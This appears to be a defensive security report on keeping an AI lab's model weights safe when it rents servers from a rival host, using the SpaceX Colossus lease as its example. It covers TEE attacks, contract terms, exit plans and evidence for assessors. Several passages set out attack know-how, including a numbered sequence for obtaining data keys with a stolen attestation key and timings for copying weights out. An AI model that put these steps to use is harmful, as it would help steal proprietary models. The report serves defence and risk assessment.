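None of these teams copied a large model from a data centre. The closest parallel is Chuang and colleagues' attack on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key inside their TEEs. They obtained the master key by extracting a private key from a single machine. A lab that gives the same data keys to every server at a site has a similar weakness.

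*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a 2026 attack that used software alone, with no interposer, to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers took over the small security processor inside the chip, then exploited a flaw in the component that protects its permanently stored secrets. Milan is several years old, so a lab can leave it off the approved list. But the result shows that an attacker may be able to extract a chip's most important secret without entering the building.

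### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one look at memory

In the example of a two-terabyte model on 72 GPUs, the rack runs 18 confidential virtual machines, and each one receives four of the 72 data keys. An attacker who read everything in one virtual machine's memory would get an eighteenth of the model. One stolen attestation key could be enough to get all of it:

1. The host sets up an ordinary computer and writes a report stating that it is a protected machine running the lab's approved software. It signs the report with the stolen key.
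2. The lab's verifier finds a valid signature, the right measurements and the fresh random number that it asked for.
3. The lab's key service encrypts the data keys so that only this machine can read them, and sends them.
4. The host decrypts the weight files, which are already in its storage.

The host can repeat the request until it has all 72 data keys, without touching the lab's GPUs or disturbing the service. The stolen attestation key can keep working until someone discovers the theft. Sakurai notes that updating the chip's security firmware changes this key, but an attacker who still has access to the server can extract the new one.

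The lab does have one record of the theft, because its own key service logs every release. The lab should match each release to a restart it knows about and allow only one release per restart. A host could then use a forged report only in place of a real machine's report. That machine would fail to load its part of the model, and the lab could investigate before releasing the keys again. By then the host might have some of the data keys, but probably not all 72.

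AMD servers are less exposed to this theft. Sakurai explains that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can reach them. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key belonging to a program inside the virtual machine. That could still matter to a lab, because its loader briefly holds the data keys in the same kind of memory.

### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as out of scope, meaning their products were not designed to stop them. In its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against a physical attacker, and no protection against one who alters memory or restores old contents. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on newer servers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted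 Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD will not provide a fix.

Nvidia also leaves physical attack off the list of threats that its confidential virtual machines protect against. So none of the companies whose signatures a lab relies on promises protection against physical attack by the data centre's owner. RAND made resistance to physical attack a condition for using confidential computing at SL4, and by the chipmakers' own account these products don't meet it.

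The weakness comes from a design trade-off. Intel's earlier version of SGX for desktop computers encrypted the same data differently each time, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte with simpler encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no update can change this on existing processors, so a lab would have to wait for new ones.

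For fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, Intel recommends an integrity setting that detects some memory tampering and helps against attacks like Battering RAM. A lab should ask for it, though it probably wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without altering it.

### Whom each countermeasure binds

The chips don't stop physical attacks, so the lab has to make these attacks harder to carry out and hide. The table sorts the main measures by attacker.

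| Measure | Remote intruder | Single technician | Host's management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and cameras under the lab's control | No effect | Strong | Moderate: it can remove them, but the lab would notice |
| Tamper-evident racks | No effect | Strong if the lab inspects them | Moderate |
| Attestation only from machines on the lab's list | Stops fake machines that use keys from elsewhere | The same | Forces it to attack a server on the list |
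| Parts tracking | No effect | Good | Weak if the host keeps the records |
| Scrambled weights in GPU memory | Slows some attacks | Slows some attacks | Weak |
| Egress limit | Strong against bulk copying | None against someone who carries out a drive | None if the host controls the switch |

#### Guards, cameras and seals

Cameras deter technicians whether the host or the lab owns them, but they deter the host's management only if the recordings go straight to the lab and a gap in them sets off an alarm there. Guards will follow the instructions of whoever pays them, so they deter management only if the lab pays them.

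Tamper-evident seals can show that someone has opened a rack or server, but they don't keep anyone out. The lab can put numbered seals on rack doors and server lids, photograph them and check them on an irregular schedule. It can also install switches that alert it when a door or lid opens. A skilled attacker may be able to copy or bypass a seal, so seals are most useful alongside cameras.

The lab's strongest protection during a repair is an employee who stands beside the technician. Keeping five escorts on duty at all hours takes about 25 people, who would cost less than $4 million a year at $150,000 each. Anthropic's lease cost $15 billion a year at the June rate. It is harder to get a host to accept a competitor's staff in its halls, especially at a site like Colossus 2, where the host trains its own models.

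An escort also has to know what a normal server looks like. An interposer is a visible extra part, and someone comparing the open server with a photograph of a clean one has a fair chance of spotting it. If a server has been offline for hours without explanation, the lab should not give it keys until a lab employee has looked inside.

#### Tracking parts

The lab should record the serial number of every processor, board, memory module and drive in its servers, and of every part that enters or leaves its area. Incoming parts matter as much as outgoing ones, which most parts-tracking systems concentrate on because a drive may contain weights. A replacement memory module that has been through the host's workshop could carry an interposer, so the lab should prefer sealed parts from the manufacturer and choose at random which spare the technician uses.

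When a server leaves the data hall, the lab should remove it from the list of machines that may receive keys. Otherwise the host could take it to a workbench, extract its attestation key without anyone watching, and use that key months later.

### Binding attestation to known machines and places

Ordinary attestation accepts any genuine chip with the right firmware and software. An attacker could therefore buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use it to request the lab's data keys. Sakurai designed TEE Anchor to prevent this. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the signed report or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation signs a certificate for each machine it trusts, and the verifier accepts a report only if the processor's identifier matches one of those certificates. The organisation can also cancel a machine's certificate without waiting for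 the chipmaker.

This stops a forged report from an outside machine, even though the signature is valid, because the manufacturer's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and a rival host has that access.

Several other schemes have a similar purpose. They differ mainly in who vouches for the machine:

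| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Weakness against a rival host |
|---|---|---|
| VLEK (AMD) | AMD, which certifies keys for each registered cloud company | Shows only that the machine belongs to the host |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements (Intel) | The machine's owner | The owner is normally the host |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, using a security chip (TPM) or a virtual version of one | The host issues the certificate |
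| Proof of Cloud | Independent organisations that check machines and vote on them | A check doesn't show what happens to the machine afterwards |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, including the lab | A key stolen from a listed machine still passes |

A certificate from Google is enough for a bank that trusts Google, but a lab that distrusts its host can't rely on the host's word and should draw up and sign the list of servers itself. The host could then no longer use a key from another server in its fleet, and would have to open one of the servers the lab is watching. The list therefore makes the guards and cameras far more valuable, but does little to stop the host without them.

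TEE Anchor benefits a lab because the lab can run it alone, and on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Sakurai presents speed as an advantage of the scheme. Each operation takes less than 10 milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 to 550 for a signed report from a TPM under the Data Center Execution Assurance scheme. The difference is irrelevant for a server that starts once a month.

The list also can't undo an attack made before the lease. A host that used the servers first, as xAI did at Colossus 1, could in principle have extracted their keys. Sakurai suggests resetting any stored information that someone could later use to forge reports, and mentions a factory reset that Intel provides for SGX. On the first day, the lab's staff should inspect each server and then watch the reset before the lab adds the machine to its list.

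### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

Confidential computing apparently leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Jain and colleagues built a program, CloakLM, to make a raw copy of that memory harder to use.

Serving software normally stores weights in regular blocks. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order and scatters them across the memory in two-megabyte pieces, which it can move again while the model runs. The GPU keeps a map of the pieces, so the serving software still finds the weights where it expects them. CloakLM also fills the spare capacity on the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data through it.

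Jain and colleagues gave their test attacker the model's architecture and one correct pair of input and output to check guesses against. Starting from a dump of the GPU's memory, the attacker grouped neighbouring pieces and tried different orders until the model gave the right output. This rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. The meaningless traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

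The overhead was small. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add roughly half a minute in the two-terabyte example if all the GPUs loaded at once. Moving the pieces took 1.5 to 3 seconds and did not noticeably affect the service when done once every 1,500 steps.

These results don't transfer easily to a frontier model at a rival's site. The models had 8 to 30 billion parameters and ran on one or two GPUs. Jain and colleagues also tested CloakLM against an attacker who taps the connection to the GPU, but they simulated the tapping in software. The stolen model was a small binary classifier, and its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

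A bigger problem is that CloakLM's protection relies on trusting the operating system, hypervisor and firmware of the machine that runs the model, and a host may control two of those. Anyone who can read the map of where the pieces of the weights are stored can put them back in order. GPUs commonly keep such maps in the same memory as the data, so a thorough enough memory dump might contain both.

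A rival could also find a cleverer method than trying one order after another. Each two-megabyte piece still holds about two million one-byte weights in their original sequence, and people who train models might be able to match the pieces by their statistical patterns. Jain and colleagues aim to make rebuilding the model cost more than training an equivalent one, and they don't promise secrecy. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and a failed eight-hour attack is weak evidence that a skilled competitor would have to spend nearly that much to reassemble the pieces.

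Scrambling is still worth considering as an extra layer, particularly since it needs only about 300 lines of code and no special hardware. But CloakLM depends on Nvidia's software, so a lab would need its own version for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Those chips apparently have no confidential mode, so they would benefit more from scrambling.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a set of machines in a given time. It relies on a model being much larger than its answers. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the link speed, and two terabytes is 16 trillion bits.

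| Cap on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 32 megabits a second | 5.8 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |

A longer transfer gives the lab more time to notice it. If the lab has a 10% chance each day of detecting the theft, it would catch a 4.4-hour transfer about 2% of the time and an 18.5-day transfer about 86% of the time. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so weights can arrive as fast as the network allows.

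The bandwidth cap can't be lower than what the service needs to send its answers. A service that sends a million tokens a second at four bytes each needs 32 megabits a second for its answers alone, so a cap of 10 megabits a second would suit only a service less than a third of that size.

A typical token contains about four bytes of text, but services that stream answers often wrap each piece of text in much more data. At 100 bytes a token, the same service would need 800 megabits a second, and a thief using that much capacity could send out the whole model in under six hours. The lab should therefore send bare tokens through the capped link and add the wrapping on the other side, using machines that never hold weights.

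An intruder has to share the link with the lab's users. If the link is capped at 40 megabits per second and the service uses 32, the intruder has eight left, and copying the weights takes 23 days. If traffic halves at night, the intruder has 24 megabits per second, unless the lab lowers the cap when demand falls. The intruder can also halve the transfer time by storing each weight in half a byte instead of one, which makes the copy somewhat worse.

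The lab should cap each server as well as the whole site, because otherwise one hijacked server could use the site's entire allowance. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 copies of the model. Each copy then needs only 32 kilobits a second, and sending the weights out at that speed would take almost 16 years. To go faster, an intruder would have to send different parts of the model from hundreds of servers at once, which is harder to do and easier to notice.

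These measures work well against an intruder who broke in over the internet, but they do nothing against a person inside. Someone who can copy the decrypted weights onto a drive at one gigabyte a second needs 33 minutes, and can then carry the drive out of the building. An employee who controls the switch that enforces the cap can raise the cap or bypass it with another cable.

The lab can make this harder by enforcing the cap on its own equipment, in a sealed rack covered by the lab's cameras. A link that physically cannot go faster is better than a fast link configured to run slowly, because nobody can change its speed remotely. Even then, a host that had used a forged attestation report to get the data keys wouldn't need to send anything through the capped link, because the encrypted files are in the host's own storage, on the other side of the cap.

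### Can a lab defend against a determined host?

In the dispute over Anthropic's security commitment, critics argued that it is close to impossible to protect decrypted weights from a host with unlimited physical access. Others replied that companies routinely handle this kind of risk with both technical and human controls. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, run data centres for secret American government work, and presumably know how to watch their own staff. On this view, the critics should name a specific attack that the existing controls would miss.

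TEE.fail comes close to that attack. It is cheap, it works on current servers that pass every check, and Intel and AMD don't plan to fix it. The government's data centres are only a partial answer, because a host may not guard its ordinary halls in the same way. Controls that the host runs on its own staff would not stop its management.

No published TEE would reliably protect a frontier model from a skilled team that had the server to itself for a week. A lab can make that kind of access harder to get by signing its own list of machines, sending an escort to every repair and checking every key release against a known restart. The host would then have to open a watched server, hide a device in it, extract the key and use it in a way that matches the lab's log. Each step requires people who may make a mistake or reveal the attack.

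Whether theft pays depends heavily on the chance of discovery. In Habryka's example, a host with a 10% chance of being caught would profit from theft unless discovery cost it more than 30% of its value. If the lab's precautions raised that chance to 50%, a loss of just over 6% would make theft unprofitable. A host with tens of billions of dollars in rent at stake could easily lose that much.

For ordinary commercial models, then, a lab can reasonably rely on cost, detection and deterrence when renting from a rival, provided that the lab controls the detection. If the host runs the cameras, keeps the parts records and signs the list of machines, the pessimists' conclusion holds, because the host's management can steal the weights and erase the evidence.

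Deterrence is a weaker safeguard for models that could help someone cause mass harm. A state that has placed an agent among the technicians may not care about the data centre's lost rent. If the lab discovered the theft a week later, it might win compensation in court, but it wouldn't get the weights back.

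## Writing the contract and planning the exit

No hardware on sale reliably stops a determined host from copying a running model, so part of the lab's protection has to come from its contract. The contract can give the lab the right to inspect the site, be told about incidents and collect damages. It also sets how quickly either company can end the arrangement. If the lab serves millions of users from a rival's building, a sudden end could harm it as much as a theft would.

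### Promises about access and staff

The best public model for a no-access clause is in AWS's service terms, which apply to every AWS customer. In the wording reprinted in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, AWS states that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro servers and have no technical means of getting it.

If Amazon's management ordered new firmware that let staff in, the term would become false and Amazon would breach the contract. The term probably gives little protection to a model on Bedrock, which AWS's own team runs.

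Some neocloud contracts are public too. CoreWeave filed its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers bare-metal servers, after removing confidential passages. It also filed a *Master Services Agreement* with Meta that includes security standards and a data-protection addendum. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* reproduces clauses that allow CoreWeave to use a customer's data only to provide the service and require it to ensure that everyone authorised to access the data has a duty of confidentiality.

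That duty assumes that some of the host's people have access. A lab renting from a rival should ask for a stricter clause barring anyone at the host from reading, copying or decrypting the weights, or helping others do so. The definition of weights should include partial copies, memory contents and data keys. A separate clause should forbid the host from studying the model's architecture or training its own models on the lab's model outputs.

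SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses only that Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and related data. Ownership alone doesn't prohibit the host from inspecting them. SpaceX also supplies computing capacity to Cursor, which makes coding software, and told investors that it expects access to Cursor's data to improve Grok. That deal differs from Anthropic's because Cursor agreed to work with SpaceX on models, but a lab that wants no such use of its data should rule it out explicitly in the contract.

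A lab can adapt its contract terms for staff from OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, which require subcontractors' staff to have screening, yearly security training and written confidentiality obligations. Subcontractors must also confirm periodically that their staffing plan is accurate. Nobody on the plan may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval.

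The contract could require a rival host to assign the lab's racks to a named team of technicians and administrators who don't work on the host's own models and don't report to anyone who does. A ban on doing both jobs at the same time would still let a technician service the lab's racks on Friday and join the Grok team on Monday, so the lab could ask for a waiting period of six months or a year between the two.

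### Inspections, incident reports and damages

A lab needs the right to inspect the data centre at short notice, bring its own experts, and see original logs, repair records and camera recordings. If the competitor refuses to let the lab's engineers into halls where it trains its own models, the two companies could agree on an outside inspector who owes confidentiality to both.

The contract should require the operator to report suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, including a server that someone opened without a work order or an hour of missing camera footage. The deadline should be hours rather than days. If a thief has taken a data key but not yet the encrypted files, the lab can still re-encrypt the files and delete the old copies, but after three days it is probably too late to do so.

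Damages clauses often cover less than they seem to. In one public contract, CoreWeave agrees to cover claims that outsiders bring against its customer over a security incident. Such a clause would help if users sued the lab over leaked prompts, but it wouldn't compensate the lab for its own loss if someone stole the weights.

Cloud contracts also commonly cap the provider's liability, often at about a year's fees. That would be $1.8 billion for Reflection AI, at $150 million a month, and about $37 billion for Anthropic at SpaceX's full rate. A small tenant with a valuable model could therefore recover only a fraction of its loss. The lab should ask for no cap on liability for deliberate theft. It could also agree a fixed sum in advance so that it wouldn't have to prove its losses, but the sum has to be a reasonable estimate because American courts won't enforce a penalty.

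The contract can also treat it as a breach in itself if the host can't produce the logs or footage for a period when someone opened a server. Otherwise a host that erased the evidence would be better off than one that kept it.

The risk of losing rent is also a deterrent, but perhaps a weaker one than the size of the rent suggests. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But SpaceX has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers because frontier computing is scarce. If so, losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX much less than a third of its revenue, which makes a strong damages clause more important for the lab.

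### What is public about the Colossus terms

Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has published the Colossus agreements. In May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its October prospectus, but *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists none with SpaceX among the material contracts.

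The summaries in the companies' filings show that the notice period has stayed the same, but the date when either side can first give notice has moved. The first row comes from the passage Willison quotes, and the last from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Filing | When either side may give 90 days' notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, 20 May 2026 | No initial period mentioned | 90 days after notice |
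| SpaceX, 1 June 2026 | After the first three months | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, 26 October 2026 | From January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | Early April and late May 2027 |

In late May, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took this to mean 180 days followed by a right to cancel on 90 days' notice. The June filing suggests a shorter minimum, with the 180 days made up of the first three months and the 90-day notice period.

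Anthropic's $120.5 billion is a spending ceiling that the companies can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). The only such condition that Cape Fear Advisors quote from the prospectus is the 90 days' notice. SpaceX's deal with Google has a more detailed condition. If SpaceX delivers late, Google can terminate the deal or take fewer chips at a reduced fee after a month's grace period (Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*).

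#### Musk's "harm humanity" condition

Shortly after the companies announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release had no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Euronews (2026) found no confirmation either. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

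No public filing appears to contain the condition. It is not in SpaceX's June description of the agreements or in the terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from Anthropic's prospectus. It could still be in the unpublished contracts, but if it isn't, a post on X would not normally make it part of them.

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX will hardly need the condition, because it can give 90 days' notice without a reason. A harm clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX take the machines back immediately, or before January. A lab that must accept such a clause should insist on a written definition of harm, a ruling by an independent arbitrator, and continued service until that ruling.

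### Encryption doesn't keep the service running

Confidential computing hides the weights from the host but doesn't give the lab control over electricity, cooling or network cables. The lab can therefore lose the service in an afternoon, even if it holds every key and runs every server in confidential mode. It has to treat loss of service as a separate risk, with its own defences.

The notice period at Colossus is much shorter than the time it normally takes to replace the capacity. SpaceX's prospectus gives an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data centre online. SpaceX took 122 days for the first cluster at Colossus 1 and 91 days for the first at Colossus 2, and presents both as exceptionally fast. Even at that speed, a lab that started building on the day it received notice would finish after the notice period ended.

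Anthropic has other suppliers, but much of its future capacity is uncertain. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of its computing commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. SpaceX could have withdrawn all its machines by the end of May.

The right to cancel gives the host bargaining power even if the host never uses it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel when computing was scarce and offer the same machines back at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if computing became cheap, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (Ifeng 凤凰网, 2026). That is true, but Anthropic's risk is greater, because it might be unable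 to serve its customers, while SpaceX would lose income.

Musk has also made reassuring promises. In May he offered a "reasonable off-ramp", though he added that SpaceX might need the capacity back if supply became very tight. In July, replying to a suggestion that he could kill Anthropic, he wrote that he would never cut it off (Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026)). The longer quotation in the Miami Herald adds "in a way that hurt them badly". Neither promise includes a number that Anthropic could enforce. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance that the deal would last two years at 80%, and thought Musk changing his mind was a bigger risk than any provision.

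Spare capacity elsewhere protects the service better than the host's promises do. Suppose a host supplies 20% of a lab's capacity, and the lab normally uses 90% of the total. If the host leaves, only 80% remains, and the lab has to turn away one request in nine. To avoid this, it would have to keep normal use at or below 80%. A lab short of chips is unlikely to leave a fifth of them idle, but it can plan which work to pause first, such as research experiments or serving free accounts.

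The lab should also ask for contract terms that make an exit less disruptive: a longer notice period, a withdrawal in stages, a fixed price until the last server has gone, and a ban on cutting power or network access except in a genuine emergency.

### Proving a theft in court

In the United States, a lab would probably sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It would have to show that the weights were valuable because they were secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect them, and that the host obtained or used them improperly. The lab's encryption, access rules and confidentiality clauses are evidence of reasonable measures, and leaving readable weights on the host's drives would weaken the case.

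A court can order the host to stop using the weights, compensate the lab for its losses and hand over what the host gained. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award as much as twice that amount on top. But the Act doesn't treat reverse engineering as improper, so a host that trained a model on the public answers of the lab's model might escape a trade secret claim. The contract should therefore forbid such training separately.

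A direct copy would be fairly easy to recognise if the lab's experts could examine it. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights don't line up, whereas a stolen copy's weights usually stay close to the original's even after further training. A thief can reorder the model's internal units to disguise the copy, but an expert can often match them up again.

To examine a suspected copy of its weights, the lab needs enough facts to persuade a judge that a theft may have happened. Those facts are hard to get because the host can keep the copy inside its own building and use it only for research. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, got its evidence against Uber partly by luck, when a supplier accidentally copied Waymo on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. If a host only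 studied the model's architecture, an examination would find no matching weights.

A lab can mark each host's copy of the weights so that a stolen copy can be traced to its host. For example, it could choose 1,000 weights and round each one up or down in a secret random pattern that differs for each host. A copy taken from SpaceX would match SpaceX's pattern in all 1,000 places, and a copy from anywhere else would match in about 500. Even if later training left only 600 matches, that would be more than six standard deviations above chance. The lab should deposit the patterns with an outside party beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing them after a theft. The mark would not show who took the copy, and a thief with copies from two hosts could find marked weights by comparing them.

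### When a government orders the host to hand over data

A government can bypass the contract by ordering the host to hand over data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data in their possession, custody or control, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act deals with communications and customer records, so an order for a model's weights would raise new legal questions.

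The Act changes little at Colossus, because American courts already have jurisdiction over SpaceX and its machines in Tennessee. It matters more to a European lab that rents from Amazon in Frankfurt, because files stored there are still subject to American orders. Other governments also have powers over hosts on their territory.

The Act doesn't create a power to make a provider decrypt data. A host that has never held the key can hand over only what it has:

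| What the host has | What an investigator learns without the lab's key |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weight files and wrapped data keys | Their number and size, but not the weights |
| Account, billing and network records | How much capacity the lab uses, and when |
| Users' encrypted traffic | Its timing and volume |
| Servers that are switched off | Firmware and serial numbers, and anything the lab left unencrypted on a drive |
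| Running servers | Possibly the weights, if the investigator can defeat the trusted execution environment (TEE) |

The last row is the exception, and an agency might also want the host's help with it. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go. A host that writes its servers' firmware could face a similar demand.

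If the lab keeps the key, a government with authority over the lab can still order it to decrypt the weights, but the lab will know about the order and can challenge it. The contract should require the host to send investigators to the lab first, contest orders that are too broad, hand over the minimum, and warn the lab unless the law forbids it. Some orders do forbid warning the lab, so the lab can't take the host's silence as proof that the host has received none.

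### Leaving the site

A lab should write its exit plan before it uploads any weights, and practise it on a few servers. An orderly departure has five steps:

1. Move the traffic. The lab shifts requests to other sites in stages, checks that those sites can cope, and lets unfinished requests finish. It can verify this itself from its own request logs.
2. Revoke the keys. The lab disables this host's key-encryption key, removes the servers from its approved list and cancels every account there. It then restarts one server and checks that the key service refuses it. The lab can verify this step if it runs the key service. If the key was in the host's service, the lab has to take the host's word that no backup survives.
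3. Clear the memory. The lab's software overwrites the memory of the GPUs and main processors and reports each success, and then the host cuts the power. The lab can verify the overwriting on every server that its software still controls, but not on one that has crashed, lost its connection or gone for repair.
4. Destroy or wipe the drives. A drive that has held only encrypted files is unreadable once every copy of the key has gone. A drive that may have held decrypted weights should go through a shredder, because overwriting can miss the spare areas of a solid-state drive. A lab employee can watch the shredding and tick off serial numbers, but can't see backups that the host made elsewhere.
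5. Collect the evidence. The lab gathers the logs of key releases, repairs and visits, the camera recordings and the photographs of seals. It also gets an executive's signed statement that the host has kept no copy of the weights or keys. The lab can vouch for its own records but can't verify the statement, although a false one would help it in court.

The first three steps must run in order: moving the traffic, revoking the keys, then clearing the memory. If the lab revoked the keys before moving the traffic, any server that restarted during the move would drop out of service. If it cleared the memory before revoking the keys, a server might restart automatically and load the weights again.

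The lab also has to account for every server on its list. At a site with 27,500 servers, a 99.9% success rate in clearing memory would leave about 28 unaccounted for. The contract should keep power, network and building access available until someone has checked each of those. At $3.1 billion a month, returning all of SpaceX's capacity a day late would cost about $100 million, so the lab should clear and return the servers in batches.

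The lab should receive copies of the host's logs and recordings from the first day of the lease, since a host that has locked the lab out may not hand them over. It should keep them for years after leaving, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act's three-year limit for suing starts when the lab discovers the theft or should have discovered it, which may be long after the lease has ended.

If the lab suspects that the host is stealing the weights, it should instead revoke the keys and clear the memory immediately, then deal with the lost capacity. If the host cuts the power in retaliation, it will interrupt the service, but the weights will fade from the GPUs' memory and the servers won't be able to reload them. A host that wants the weights is more likely to leave the power on and disconnect the lab. The lab should therefore install software, before there is any sign of a dispute, that erases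 the weights when its permit expires.

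## Checking the claims, with Colossus as the example

A lab with good inspection rights can send its own engineers to look at the servers. Most others who need to know whether the weights are safe, such as the lab's directors, insurers and large clients, have to judge from documents. Some documents are much stronger evidence than others, mainly because they depend less on the host's honesty.

### Six kinds of evidence

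The table starts with the evidence that requires the most trust in the host and ends with the evidence that requires the least.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement | What the company is willing to say in public | That it is true and complete |
| A contract term | What the host has promised, and what breaking the promise would cost | That the host keeps the promise, or that someone would find out if it didn't |
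| A SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | That an outside auditor found the host following its own stated rules | That the rules cover the right building, and that management doesn't override them |
| An outside design review | That specialists found no way around the protection in the design | That the host built the system as designed and hasn't weakened it since |
| Published source code | What a program would do, to anyone able to read it | That the host runs this program |
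| Attestation that the lab checks itself | Which hardware, firmware and software started on a machine | That nobody at the site attacks the chips |

An assessor can't rely on the last row alone, because attestation doesn't show who has a key to the rack or who can log in to the management network. To check that, the assessor needs documents, interviews and a visit.

Company statements also vary in reliability. American investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so a statement there deserves more trust than a post on X. But companies write prospectuses for investors, and usually describe prices and notice periods in far more detail than security measures.

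#### Certificates

SOC 2 is an American auditing standard for companies that handle other people's data. An accounting firm compares the company's controls with published criteria. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its certificate shows that a company has a process for finding and treating risks, but gives almost no information about any particular server.

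In both cases the host largely decides what the auditor examines. An assessor should check that the audit covered the building where the weights are and the period of the lease. The lab's own SOC 2 report may have a similar gap, because the standard lets a company leave out its suppliers and list the controls it assumes they have. A bank that reads the lab's report may therefore learn nothing about the lab's hosts.

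Auditors also work from samples. At nine repairs a day, technicians would open about 3,300 servers a year. If someone fitted an interposer during one of those repairs, an auditor who examined 25 of them would have less than a 1% chance of picking that one. Sampling can show that a host routinely skips its own procedures, but it is a poor way to find a single theft, especially if the host's management supplies the records.

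#### The review of AWS Nitro

The best-known outside review of a host's protections against its own staff covers Amazon's Nitro System. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's architecture. According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the review focused on specific claims AWS had made about the security of Nitro's APIs, the commands its operators and software use to manage the servers.

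NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would compromise those claims, according to the passage AWS quotes. The claims include that AWS employees have no way to log in to the underlying server and that no administrative command can reach customers' content. These are the right claims to test if a lab is worried about a rogue administrator.

The review is less helpful to a lab that is worried about Amazon's management. The reviewers checked whether anyone could get in through the system as AWS designed it. A lab with a rival host also needs to know whether the host could change the design, for example by signing new firmware, and whether anyone outside the company would notice. AWS paid for the review and supplied the claims, which is normal and doesn't make the findings wrong.

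An architecture review also can't establish that every running server matches the design. This one predates the Nitro Isolation Engine, so it doesn't cover Amazon's newest protections. In the French edition of the report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (2023), NCC Group disclaims responsibility for errors or omissions. Such disclaimers are standard, but a lab that relied on the review and lost its weights would probably have no claim against the reviewers.

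#### Source code and attestation

Published source code and attestation are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. If the lab compiles the published code with a reproducible build and gets the same hash that the hardware signed, it knows which code started on the machine.

With attestation, the lab no longer has to rely on the host's claims about the software, but attacks such as TEE.fail can still forge the signature. Attestation therefore belongs at the bottom of the table only if the lab also has good evidence about who can open the servers.

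### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can check most of the claims by asking six questions. The evidence for each answer should come from the lab's records or from a test, because the host could have edited its records.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where do decrypted weights exist? | A diagram of every place the weights go, checked by searching disks, crash files and backups on a few servers | "The weights are encrypted", with no account of what happens while the model runs |
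| Who controls the release policy? | The policy, the names of everyone who can change it, and a test in which an unapproved machine asks for a key and fails | The host can edit the policy, or it runs the key service |
| Which firmware does the lab accept? | The approved list, with minimum versions, and a failed attempt to start a server with old firmware | Anything that the manufacturer has signed |
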